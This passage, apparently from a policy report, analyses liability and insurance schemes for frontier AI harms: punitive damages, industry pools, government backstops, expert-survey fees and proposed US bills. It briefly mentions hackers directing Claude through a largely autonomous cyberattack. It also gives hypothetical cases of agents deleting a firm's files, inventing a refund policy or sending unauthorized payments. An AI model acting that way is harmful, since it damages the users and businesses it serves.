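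Trout accepts much of the criticism, but he argues in his 2026 article that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form, and that even crude premiums help. A premium based on size rises as a company deploys its product more widely, so it discourages reckless expansion even if it does not reward care. This works for harms that grow with sales but does nothing about a model that causes trouble before its release, where Trout himself sees the most room for improvement.

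The two sides are partly describing different markets. Cyber insurers compete for thousands of customers, most of them too small to justify an engineer's visit. The nuclear insurers had a monopoly and fewer than 100 sites to cover. Frontier AI developers are also few, and an insurer with several hundred million dollars at stake on one of them would have good reason to look closely. Businesses that use AI are more like the cyber insurers' customers, so Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about them. It is still unclear whether an inspector would know what to look for at a frontier developer. Nuclear engineers could trace a meltdown to a stuck valve and misread instruments. Nobody can yet trace a model's failure to its causes with much confidence, although, as Trout says, testers can attack a live AI system far more cheaply than they could test a reactor to destruction.

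### Charging for the catastrophe in smaller cases

In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil starts from the judgment-proof problem, which is that a firm cannot pay damages larger than its assets. He would address it with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, instead of an insurer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes collecting them while the firm can still pay, after a smaller accident reveals the risk of an uninsurable one. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

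The simplest version of the sum is:

punitive damages per case = expected yearly harm the firm will never pay for ÷ yearly chance of such a case

The developer without a cap causes $500 million of expected harm a year but could pay for only $100 million of it, which leaves $400 million uncovered. Suppose the same weakness also creates a 1 in 20 yearly chance of a smaller accident that does $50 million of harm. After such an accident, the court would add $8 billion of punitive damages ($400 million ÷ 0.05). If the safety measure halves the risk of both accidents, it saves the developer an expected $50 million a year on the catastrophe, $200 million on punitive damages, and about $1 million on compensation for the smaller accident. The total matches the measure's value to society and exceeds its cost of $100 million a year, so the developer buys it.

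The method could also undo some of the harm a cap does. With a $15 billion cap on liability for the catastrophe, the missing amount would be $485 million and the punitive award would rise to $9.7 billion. A legislature would only have to exempt the smaller cases from the cap.

The result depends on the precaution working against both accidents. Suppose the developer finds a filter that halves the smaller accidents and does nothing about the catastrophe. It saves about $201 million a year, while society gains only about $1 million. The developer would spend heavily to remove the warning signs and would then look safer than it was. Weil concedes this problem and proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one. That is the right principle, but a jury would have to decide how much a precaution the firm did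 not take would have changed the odds of a disaster that did not happen. Weil hopes that safety researchers can supply the estimates.

Nobody yet has the probability estimates needed to set the award. If the true yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the correct award in the example would be $800 million instead of $8 billion, and a court would have no reliable way to choose between the two. The method also fails if warning cases occur less than about once in 250 years, because the award would then exceed the developer's $100 billion in assets and the firm would be judgment-proof again. In a post for LawAI, Weil acknowledges that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that give no warning, and that courts could not reasonably hold one laboratory responsible when its release makes its rivals hurry.

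American law is another obstacle. Courts ordinarily reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but here a developer could owe them even after taking reasonable care. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely satisfy the Constitution, and the ratio in the example is 160 to 1. Weil could argue that a court should compare the award with the harm the conduct risked, which the justices have sometimes considered, but they would have to accept a far more speculative harm than any they have counted before.

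The idea fits best as a supplement to regulation, although Weil gives it a larger role. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) responds to the Lawfare essay that ranked tort law below administrative regulation. It argues that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers put others at risk without paying for it. A Harvard College notice of a talk he gave in February 2026 describes a package of strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. The first two parts depend less on the unknown probabilities than the third does.

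### Who checks frontier developers now

No American agency licenses frontier models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards and protects employees who report problems. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, it limits penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Under the care rule, a $1 million penalty makes the measure that halves the catastrophic risk worth $500 a year to the developer. The law's value lies in the information it produces, which regulators, insurers and courts could all use.

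| Check on reactor owners | Nearest equivalent for frontier developers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing and inspection | California's SB 53 | Developers report, but need no permission to operate |
| Liability insurers' site inspections | A few specialist AI insurers | Small policies, and no law requires developers to buy them |
| NEIL, the owners' mutual | None | Trout and others have proposed one |
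| INPO's peer review | Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Members share practices but do not inspect one another |

CSIS describes insurance as the most important regulator of AI use in practice, and says that it is "regulating by withdrawal" as insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies. Firms still have a reason to be careful under an exclusion, because they bear their own losses. But an exclusion treats careful and careless firms alike, and the insurer does not send an engineer to inspect how they use AI. Some firms will stop using AI where they could have used it safely, and others will keep using it uninsured.

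Several proposals would replace the regulator with state-licensed private auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that an auditor chosen by the developer has a conflict of interest, and prefers compulsory insurance because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests adding catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and argues that the bonds would push laboratories toward tougher standards.

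An insurer is a better check on a firm's safety than an auditor who risks losing only a client, but the insurer's stake has to be large enough to matter. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay for only 0.06 percent of a $500 billion loss. With only $300 million at stake, insurers would have reason to worry about the many accidents that could cost them that much, but no financial reason to care whether any of them became a thousand times worse.

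## Sizing private, industry and government layers for AI

Because insurers have so little at stake, several writers want more money available to cover harm from frontier AI, some of it from developers as a group and some from taxpayers. Most of them borrow the layers of the nuclear liability system.

### Who pays first in five plans

The five plans include the coverage tower in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and the staged backstop from CSIS. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of insurance, the last of them federal. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers directly and charge them for it. The fifth, Renee Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, follows the Price-Anderson Act and adds a pricing model and government oversight. Its examples are health care tools and self-driving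 cars, so it deals with AI in use, whereas the table compares plans for developers of general-purpose models.

| Plan | Pays first | Pays next | Government pays | Developers owe in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | Private insurers | A mutual owned by developers, perhaps with catastrophe bonds | Losses above the industry's layers | Possibly security measures, disclosure and premiums |
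| CSIS | Each developer's retention | Industry pool | Losses above the pool | Their own money in the first two layers |
| Stetler | Compulsory private insurance | Industry pool for recurring, smaller losses | Reinsurance for extreme losses | Insurance, and safety practices that insurers accept |
| Trout | Private insurers, where they can | Nobody | Losses that insurers cannot cover | A fee for each training run, and answers to a regular survey |

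Unlike the nuclear pool, Stetler's industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe and leave extreme losses to federal reinsurance. Because taxpayers would bear the extreme losses, developers would have little reason to watch one another for the failures that could cause them. Stetler relies on the scheme's entry conditions to keep developers careful.

The most commonly quoted sizes are about $500 million for the private layer and the low tens of billions for the industry pool. CSIS attributes both to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which notes that the proportions in its diagram of the layers are illustrative. The text beside the diagram puts the nuclear layers at about $500 million and $13 billion. The AI figures therefore look like the nuclear ones rounded up, and nobody seems to have derived them from the damage AI could cause or what developers could pay. The same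 passage assigns the third nuclear layer to the government, but large reactors have had no federal layer since 1982. Adding one for AI would be closer to the 1957 nuclear law than to the current one.

CSIS focuses more on the order of steps than on the size of each layer. It wants the federal government to build a database of AI incidents first, then state insurance commissioners to map which losses insurers refuse to cover, and only then Congress to decide on the backstop. This order is the plan's best feature, because Congress would know what it was insuring. CSIS also argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers proved able to cover the losses, but a backstop, like the Price-Anderson cap, is a subsidy even in years without an accident.

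### Dividing the pool among five developers

The nuclear pool spreads its cost across 95 reactors, whose owners owe up to about $158 million for each, or $15 billion in total. If five AI developers shared a pool of $20 billion to $30 billion equally, each would owe $4 billion to $6 billion. That is 25 to 38 times the maximum charge per reactor, though only two or three times what a company with a dozen reactors would owe.

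Suppose the pool is $25 billion and the government pays everything above it. The table shows who would pay for three accidents, first with the $500 million retention and then with a $5 billion one.

| Who pays | $2 billion accident | $10 billion accident | $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retention of $0.5 billion** | | | |
| Developer that caused it | 0.8 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Each of the other four | 0.3 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
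| Government | 0 | 0 | 74.5 |
| **Retention of $5 billion** | | | |
| Developer that caused it | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 70.0 |

*Billions of dollars, assuming that every developer can pay.*

The developer that caused a $10 billion accident pays only about a quarter more than each competitor that did nothing wrong under the smaller retention, but six times as much under the larger one. A low retention matters less in nuclear power, because the owner also loses its reactor, whereas a developer would still have its model. Half a billion dollars is also only 0.025 percent of the value of a $2 trillion company. A legislature that wants the retention to encourage care should set it well above what insurers will sell, and let developers cover the difference from their own funds if they can prove they have the money.

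The pool also depends on the other members staying financially healthy when one fails. The nuclear pool loses about 1 percent of its money if the owner of one reactor goes bankrupt, but the AI pool would lose 20 percent if one of its five developers did. The surviving developers would probably be in trouble too, since investors would mark down every frontier developer after a catastrophe at one. A single weakness might also cause accidents at several developers at once, because they train models in similar ways and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

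Retrospective premiums are therefore riskier for AI than for reactors. Developers could pay part of the money in advance. Five developers paying $1 billion a year each would fill a $25 billion pool in five years, and the money would be there even if all of them later failed. Catastrophe bonds have the same advantage because investors pay the full sum into a trust at the start. This also makes them expensive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts their share of coverage in the cyber insurance market at about 0.5 percent. They could supplement the pool but not replace it.

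### Estimating the size of the loss

To charge a fair price for the top layer, the government has to know how large the losses might be and how likely they are. American terrorism insurance has a method for estimating their size.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and promises them federal help with the largest losses. An insurer first pays a deductible, currently 20 percent of its previous year's premiums from the relevant kinds of policy. The government then pays 80 percent of the losses above the deductible. An insurer with $1 billion of these premiums and $1.2 billion of terrorism claims would pay a $200 million deductible and $200 million of the remaining $1 billion, and the Treasury would pay the other $800 million.

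The US Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for its terrorism insurance backstop. If total insured losses stay below a threshold set by law, it must recover much or all of the money through surcharges on commercial insurance, so its duty to recover costs is weakest after the worst attacks. Britain's Pool Re charges its member insurers premiums and pays the Treasury there for its guarantee. Pool Re is the better model for AI, because charging only after a disaster gives no one a reason to prevent it, and surcharges on all businesses would fall mostly on firms that had nothing to do with it.

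The American program also runs a yearly exercise that *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying for AI. The Treasury describes a hypothetical disaster in detail, and insurers estimate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to recover. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. All but the smallest insurers must take part, and at least 90 percent of them respond. The whole terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

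Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI disaster could be far larger than a terrorist attack, and that one failure might set off others. They reply that insurers already know how to estimate the losses from many of the results, since a cyberattack does similar damage whether or not AI helped to carry it out. This argument is convincing for a cloud outage but weaker for a disaster that lasts for years or crosses borders, where the estimate depends mostly on how far the scenario's writers assume the damage spreads. They also expect the discipline of underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears, but an insurer answering a survey has no money at stake, and one that wants federal help has some reason to make the losses look large.

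### Paying experts for honest probabilities

The exercise estimates the size of a loss but not its probability. For the $100 billion accident in the table, the government's expected cost would be $74.5 million per model if each new model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it, and $7.45 million if the chance were 1 in 10,000. Trout would ask experts, including the developers, to estimate the probability and would set a fee based on their answers.

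Developers would have to participate if their training runs exceeded a threshold of effective compute, which is the amount of calculation multiplied by a measure of the methods' efficiency. They would pay a fee for each run. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and the survey would supply its likelihood. Trout prefers this to a government formula because developers know things about their models that officials do not. He notes that the nuclear indemnity fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so the only precaution that lowered it was building a smaller plant.

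The difficulty is that nobody can check an expert's estimate of a disaster that may never happen. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. The method then pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(share of experts who gave it ÷ share that experts predicted)

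Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

A small example shows why experts gain by answering honestly. Suppose a new generation of models is equally likely to be dangerous or safe before anyone looks at the evidence. If it is dangerous, 60 percent of experts will find worrying evidence, and if it is safe, 20 percent will. Each expert knows these odds but sees only their own evidence. An expert who finds worrying evidence puts the chance of danger at 75 percent and predicts that 50 percent of the others will answer "dangerous". An expert who finds none puts the chance at 33 percent and predicts that 33 percent of the others will give that answer.

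| Answer | Score if the models are dangerous | Score if they are safe | Average score a worried expert expects | Average score an unworried expert expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| "Safe" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

*Calculated on the assumption that everyone else answers honestly.*

The worried expert does best by answering "dangerous" and the unworried one by answering "safe", because each treats their own view as evidence of what others have seen and so expects it to be more common than the average prediction suggests. The result depends on most other people being honest, since an expert who thinks everyone else will lie has no reason to tell the truth.

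Developers have a reason to lie, because a lower risk estimate means a lower fee. Suppose 200 people answer the survey, "dangerous" stands for a 1 in 1,000 chance, "safe" stands for 1 in 10,000, and the fee is based on the average answer. A developer that answers "safe" instead of "dangerous" then lowers its own fee by about $335,000. It loses 0.30 points by lying, so the payment would have to exceed $1.1 million per point to keep it honest. Trout suggests either raising the payment or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. The second option is cheaper and better, because a developer's lie would then lower only its competitors' fees. Developers could still agree to lie for one another, which Trout would deter with heavy fines and rewards for whistleblowers.

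The method depends on participants predicting the answers from their private knowledge, so Trout would bar them from polling experts shortly before the official survey. But they could still read the large surveys of AI experts that other researchers already publish. A more serious problem is that honest answers can still be wrong. Nuclear insurers and the American government once gave estimates of the risk of a serious accident that differed by a factor of 50, and both may have been honest. AI experts have no record of catastrophes to learn from, so the survey would collect their guesses more faithfully than an ordinary poll but wouldn't make them much more accurate.

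The fee might also have the same weakness as the nuclear one. If the survey covers only how dangerous a model of a given size is, a developer with excellent safeguards pays as much as a careless one with a model of the same size. The fee rewards care only if the survey covers particular developers, or models with and without particular safeguards.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which gives the most public money to projects with many backers. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

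total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

If five developers each give $1 million, the government adds $20 million and the project receives $25 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the government adds nothing. The idea is that research useful to all developers deserves more help than research useful to one. But this matching also gives developers a reason to fund one another's pet projects, so the government would have to police collusion.

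### What sets off the payment

A government layer is of little use to victims if lawyers spend years arguing about whether it applies. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments later blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay on the grounds that its policies excluded warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, the day before the state's supreme court was to hear the case. The dispute over whether the attack counted as warlike took more than six years, even though nobody doubted that malware had wrecked Merck's computers.

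CSIS concludes that an AI law must define in advance which model failures count, how much loss triggers payments, and which official certifies the event.

How much each layer pays depends on what counts as one event. After September 11, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether the two planes had caused one event or two, which determined whether a limit of about $3.5 billion applied once or twice. Suppose that a faulty update to a medical model leads to wrong doses for 10,000 patients over three months, with average damages of $400,000 and a total of $4 billion. If the law treats this as one event, the developer pays its $500 million retention and $700 million of the pool's share, and each of the other four developers in the pool pays $700 million. If it treats each patient as a separate event, no event reaches the retention, and the developer pays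 all $4 billion. The developer would argue for one event and its competitors for 10,000, with $2.8 billion at stake. The statute could settle this by treating all claims from the same defect in the same version of a model within, say, 12 months as one event.

Someone also has to prove that a defect in the general-purpose model caused the loss, and not the product that another company built on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes what this would take. An investigator might have to run the same prompts through the bare model, check the data that the product's maker added, review the documents that the product looked up, and see whether the product's instructions caused the model's error. These steps are impossible without detailed logs, so a backstop that covers "foundation model failures" should require developers and their business customers to keep logs from the first day as a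 condition of cover.

In a companion paper, Trout defines a "Critical AI Occurrence" more broadly. The definition could depend on the amount of damage, particular technical failures, the type of threat (such as biological weapons), or harm to critical infrastructure, and it would include events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. Whether victims receive money should depend on the amount of damage and the kind of target, since these are the easiest criteria to establish. Near misses should fall under a reporting rule because they leave little to compensate and people could easily dispute what might have happened.

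Terrorism insurance shows what can go wrong with certification. The American program pays only for attacks that the Treasury secretary has certified. No secretary certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, so businesses whose policies covered only certified attacks could not claim. An official asked to certify an AI catastrophe would be tempted to delay, because certifying it would commit tens of billions of public dollars and publicly blame a large American company. A law could treat the event as certified after a deadline unless the official published reasons for refusing, and it could let victims appeal to a court.

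Pool Re has had to widen its trigger more than once. It originally covered damage to commercial property, and it added physical damage from cyber terrorism in 2018. After the London Bridge attack of 2017, traders in nearby Borough Market lost more than a week of business behind a police cordon, but many had no cover because their property wasn't damaged. Parliament then changed the law so that Pool Re could cover such losses. Many AI failures would stop businesses from operating without damaging anything physical, so a trigger worded like property insurance would not cover them.

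For outages, the law could avoid most of these arguments by tying payment to a simple measurement, such as the number of hours a major model was unavailable to most of its customers. Insurers already sell this kind of cover for rainfall and earthquakes. Payments would not match each victim's loss exactly, though, and no such measurement exists for a model that helps someone make a weapon.

### Misuse, copies and losses abroad

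A reactor accident happens at one site, which the operator controls, and most of the victims live nearby. Tran uses a classification that puts such accidents among the less complicated cross-border risks, even though their effects last for decades, because it is fairly clear who was hurt and by what. AI harms range from a false statement about one person to an attack on infrastructure in several countries.

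The first difference is that a model can do great damage while working as intended if a criminal gives it instructions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recounts a November 2025 case in which Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its model Claude against dozens of targets. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work without human intervention. If the law directed all claims to the developer, as nuclear law directs costs to the operator, Anthropic would owe damages for the harm the hackers caused.

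There is a reasonable case for making only the developer liable. The developer can see its customers' accounts and close them, and the hackers will never pay. Trout argues that developers are usually the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that this becomes more true as models act with less human direction. But a bank that left its systems unprotected could also have prevented some of the damage, and it would have no reason to do better if only the developer were liable. One answer is to let victims sue only the developer, and let the developer recover a share from others at fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that exclusive liability usually works this way. Whichever rule a legislature chooses, the law should specify whether the fund covers attacks by foreign states. Otherwise developers and their insurers will have the same dispute over an AI attack that Merck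 and its insurers had over NotPetya.

Openly released models are harder still. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download, copy and change it, and the developer cannot monitor, correct or withdraw the copies. Reactor owners have never had to answer for copies of their reactors modified by strangers. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company is probably liable under local law, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

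Developers pay Trout's fee when they train a model, so it raises money even from models they give away, which a levy on sales would not. The fee for an open model should also be higher, because its developer gives up the ability to stop misuse after release. A rule could make the original developer responsible for damage caused by the version it released, and make anyone who substantially retrains the model responsible for damage caused by the new version. But many people who retrain open models would have no money to pay, and a foreign developer that published its weights abroad might never have paid an American fee. The government layer would then cover losses caused by firms that had contributed nothing.

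An American model could also harm people abroad. It might cause $60 billion of damage, $25 billion of it in the United States, when the retention and pool together hold $25.5 billion. If only Americans can claim, they recover everything. If everyone can, each victim receives 42.5 cents on the dollar, unless American taxpayers make up the difference for people overseas. Foreign victims who are excluded could still sue in their own courts, which an American liability cap does not bind, and seize the developer's assets there. That could bankrupt the developer before it had paid its share at home. The five plans are mostly about American institutions, but a national cap protects a developer much less than the cap's supporters may assume if most of the developer's customers live elsewhere.

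A cap also fails for the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, as a guide to what an engineered disease might do. A $25.5 billion tower would cover about a quarter of 1 percent of that. The federal government could borrow more than any insurer, but it could not cover such a loss while the disaster was also destroying its tax base. Trout points out that governments, too, are judgment-proof if AI causes human extinction.

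Charging a fee can still make sense when nobody could pay the claim. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of $1 billion, and a developer that had to pay $1 billion before training a model would look hard for a safer way to build it. The fee works as a tax on risk, even though the indemnity attached to it is nearly worthless. This is the strongest part of Trout's plan because it works even if no layer is large enough. But setting the fee requires an estimate of the probability, which is the survey's number most likely to be wrong.

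### A levy for small harms

Most people harmed by AI will be harmed in ordinary incidents rather than catastrophes, as when an agent deletes a small firm's files, a chatbot invents a refund policy, or a hospital tool misses a diagnosis. The first two losses are usually too small to justify a lawsuit, and the third is often hard to blame on negligence. Layered coverage that starts at $500 million does not help with any of them.

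Stetler's pool is meant for recurring losses like these, but such a pool pays only what developers owe, so a victim who cannot prove a claim gets nothing. The pool would also cover the losses that private insurers are best able to handle. A no-fault fund modeled on the one for vaccine injuries would pay victims directly from a levy on AI use.

The 0.1 percent sales levy used in the subsidy calculation would raise $150 million a year, about as much as the vaccine program paid claimants in fiscal 2025. If the average award were $5,000 and each claim cost another $1,000 to handle, the fund could pay 25,000 claims a year. Paying 100,000 claims a year would require a levy of 0.4 percent. A $10 billion accident would use up 67 years of revenue from the original levy. The fund could therefore cover many small, independent losses but not large correlated ones, which is the opposite of the nuclear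 pool.

Causation would be harder to establish for AI than for vaccines. Scientists could study vaccine injuries across millions of identical doses, each recorded in a patient's medical record. AI models change every few months, and two people rarely receive the same output. By the time researchers had linked a model to a kind of injury, its developer would probably have replaced it.

Logs could support a presumption of causation in some cases, as the vaccine table does. If logs show that an agent sent a payment its user had not authorized, the fund could presume that the agent caused the loss and pay unless the developer proved otherwise. Logs would not settle a claim that months of conversation with a chatbot had damaged someone's mental health. Such claims could be serious, and some may be right, but a fund that accepted them without a good test of causation would face the problem that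 the autism petitions caused for the vaccine program. Courts should handle these mental health claims until there is better evidence.

Medical AI is probably the best place to start a fund, because hospitals keep records, independent doctors can review them, and a regulator already examines many of the tools. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* uses health care and self-driving cars as its two examples. Health care suits a fund better, because nearly every state already requires drivers to buy insurance and crash investigators can usually work out what happened.

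The fund need not protect developers from lawsuits. Congress gave vaccine manufacturers that protection because companies were leaving the market, and there is no comparable shortage of AI developers. Claimants could choose between suing and claiming from the fund, and the fund could recover its payments from negligent developers. The levy could also depend on each developer's claims record. A developer with $50 billion in sales would pay $50 million at the basic rate, and $100 million if its users' successful claims were twice the industry average for its size. This would avoid the main weakness of the flat vaccine tax, which is the same whatever a manufacturer's claims record.

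A levy also addresses Tran's doubt about using public money to support private technology. AI companies and their customers would pay for the fund, so its sponsors would not have to show that chatbots resemble vaccines.

The law would need a rule for when many small claims turn out to have one cause. For example, the tower could take over once successful claims from one defect passed $500 million. The fund could keep paying each victim a fixed sum for urgent costs, as insurers did for families who left their homes near Three Mile Island, and then recover the money from the developer and the industry pool.

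## Judging the AI liability bills now proposed

The proposed bills do much less than the layered insurance plans. Most change whom a victim can sue and what the victim must prove, without setting aside any money. A reader can compare the bills by checking whom each one protects, above what size of loss, who then compensates the victims, what the firm must do in return, and which other laws the bill displaces.

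### What Illinois SB 3444 covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) protects any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. It does not protect a hospital or software company that only uses the model.

The bill covers "critical harms", which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused or materially enabled by the model. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person had done it.

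The second part makes the bill narrower than short summaries suggest. If a faulty model took a cloud provider offline for a week and cost its customers $5 billion, the developer would stay liable, because a malfunction is not usually a crime. The developer would also stay liable if criminals directed a model step by step through a cyberattack, because that would involve human intervention. Cases in between would be hard to classify. The hackers who used Claude left most of the work to the model, and lawyers could argue for years about whether their remaining direction was "meaningful".

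The bill does not specify whether the 100 victims or the $1 billion in damage must come from one incident or fall within a set period. A developer could try to add up separate accidents over several years to reach the threshold, which would free it from paying. A careless developer sued for $900 million in damage would therefore want to prove that the true figure was $1 billion.

### What developers would owe in return

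A developer keeps the protection only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means ignoring a known serious risk. The developer must also publish a safety and security protocol that summarizes its tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. When it releases the model, it must publish a report of the results.

A developer that broke its own protocol before release would lose the protection. This gives the protocol more force than a promise, since victims could challenge the developer's compliance in court. But the condition appears to end at release. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model, yet a developer that neglected this monitoring could still claim protection if it was not reckless.

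There are also several ways around the two publications:

- A developer can skip both for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it has already evaluated.
- A developer that has produced a similar protocol qualifies if it agrees to the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models.
- It also qualifies by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency study and evaluate its models.
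- Complying with another state's substantially similar framework counts as complying with the Illinois one.

If a court found California's SB 53 similar enough, a developer that already complied with it could gain the Illinois protection without doing anything new. That weakens the best argument for the Illinois bill, which is that it gets useful information from developers in exchange for protection.

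The route through a federal agreement resembles OpenAI's 2025 request for liability protection in exchange for voluntary federal review. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support for the bill as a shift, since the company had mostly opposed restrictive bills and was now backing one that critics call unusually permissive. Anthropic would have received the same protection, so opposing the bill went against its immediate financial interest, though it also helped the company's reputation for caution. Anthropic's phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card" fairly describes the bill's effect for a careless developer but overstates it for a reckless one, which would still owe damages.

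### What SB 3444 leaves out of the nuclear model

Like the Price-Anderson Act, SB 3444 limits ordinary liability for the largest disasters. But the nuclear law makes insurers and reactor owners pay for all damage up to its cap, while SB 3444 removes a careless developer's liability without creating a fund, an insurance requirement or an industry pool to pay instead.

The nuclear law and SB 3444 also move the burden of proof in opposite directions. After a severe release of radiation, the nuclear law can stop defendants from arguing that they were not at fault. SB 3444 would require victims of the worst AI disasters to prove recklessness as well as causation, which is more than victims of smaller disasters would have to prove.

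Nuclear law directs all claims to an operator that has insurance. SB 3444 removes the defendant with the most money and leaves victims to sue whoever else was involved. If a hospital's AI agent caused the disaster, victims might have a claim against the hospital, but the hospital could go bankrupt and its insurance might exclude AI.

The bill has made little progress. The Illinois General Assembly's record for *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate moved the committee deadline three times and returned the bill to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, without a vote. Illinois lawmakers passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits from 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains, so it gives victims no new right to sue.

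### Senator Lummis's bill for professional users

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a federal bill in June 2025 that sets no minimum loss. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors its AI product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

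The bill's reasoning is that professionals have a duty to check their tools and already answer for their advice. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025) denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity", and the protection is indeed conditional. To qualify, developers would have to publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification. The specification includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's answers and the guidance given to the people who rate its outputs. Developers could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. SB 3444 requires only high-level summaries and lets developers redact proprietary information without giving reasons.

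RISE would also require developers to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity for later harm caused by the delay. Suppose a developer learned on March 1 that its tool misread certain scans and did not update the documents. Unless it was reckless, it would still be immune from liability for a patient's injury on March 20, but it could be liable for an injury on April 10 if the missing update caused it.

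RISE's weak point is that it directs responsibility to the professional without ensuring that the professional is liable whenever the tool fails. In a hypothetical case, a radiologist uses an AI tool that misses a tumor, costing the patient $3 million in lost earnings and care. If the radiologist was careless to trust the tool, she owes the money, and her malpractice insurer pays up to its limit. If she was reasonable to trust it, she owes nothing and the developer is immune, so nobody has to pay the patient.

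The bill's definition of an "error" includes false or misleading output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Negligence law exists largely to make firms prevent foreseeable harm, so the immunity covers the cases where a lawsuit would do the most good. It also covers claims by people who aren't clients. If an engineer relied on a faulty tool and a bridge collapsed, the drivers on the bridge could not sue the tool's developer. And if one fault misled thousands of doctors, their malpractice insurers would bear a correlated loss that they had not priced.

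Congress's 1998 exemption for implant suppliers was narrower than RISE's protection because it left the implant makers liable. RISE defines a developer as anyone who trains or modifies an AI product or sells it under their own brand, so it would protect both the supplier of a general model and the company that built a medical device on it. The vaccine law also protected product makers, but it provided a fund to compensate injured people.

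Lummis's bill had attracted no cosponsors, and the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no action after the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

### Federal bills that displace state law

Most tort law is state law, which Congress can preempt, or override, so a federal bill can remove victims' claims without mentioning damages. The leading federal bill on frontier AI is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It deals with "catastrophic risk" and sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The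 single-incident requirement avoids the problem of adding accidents together.

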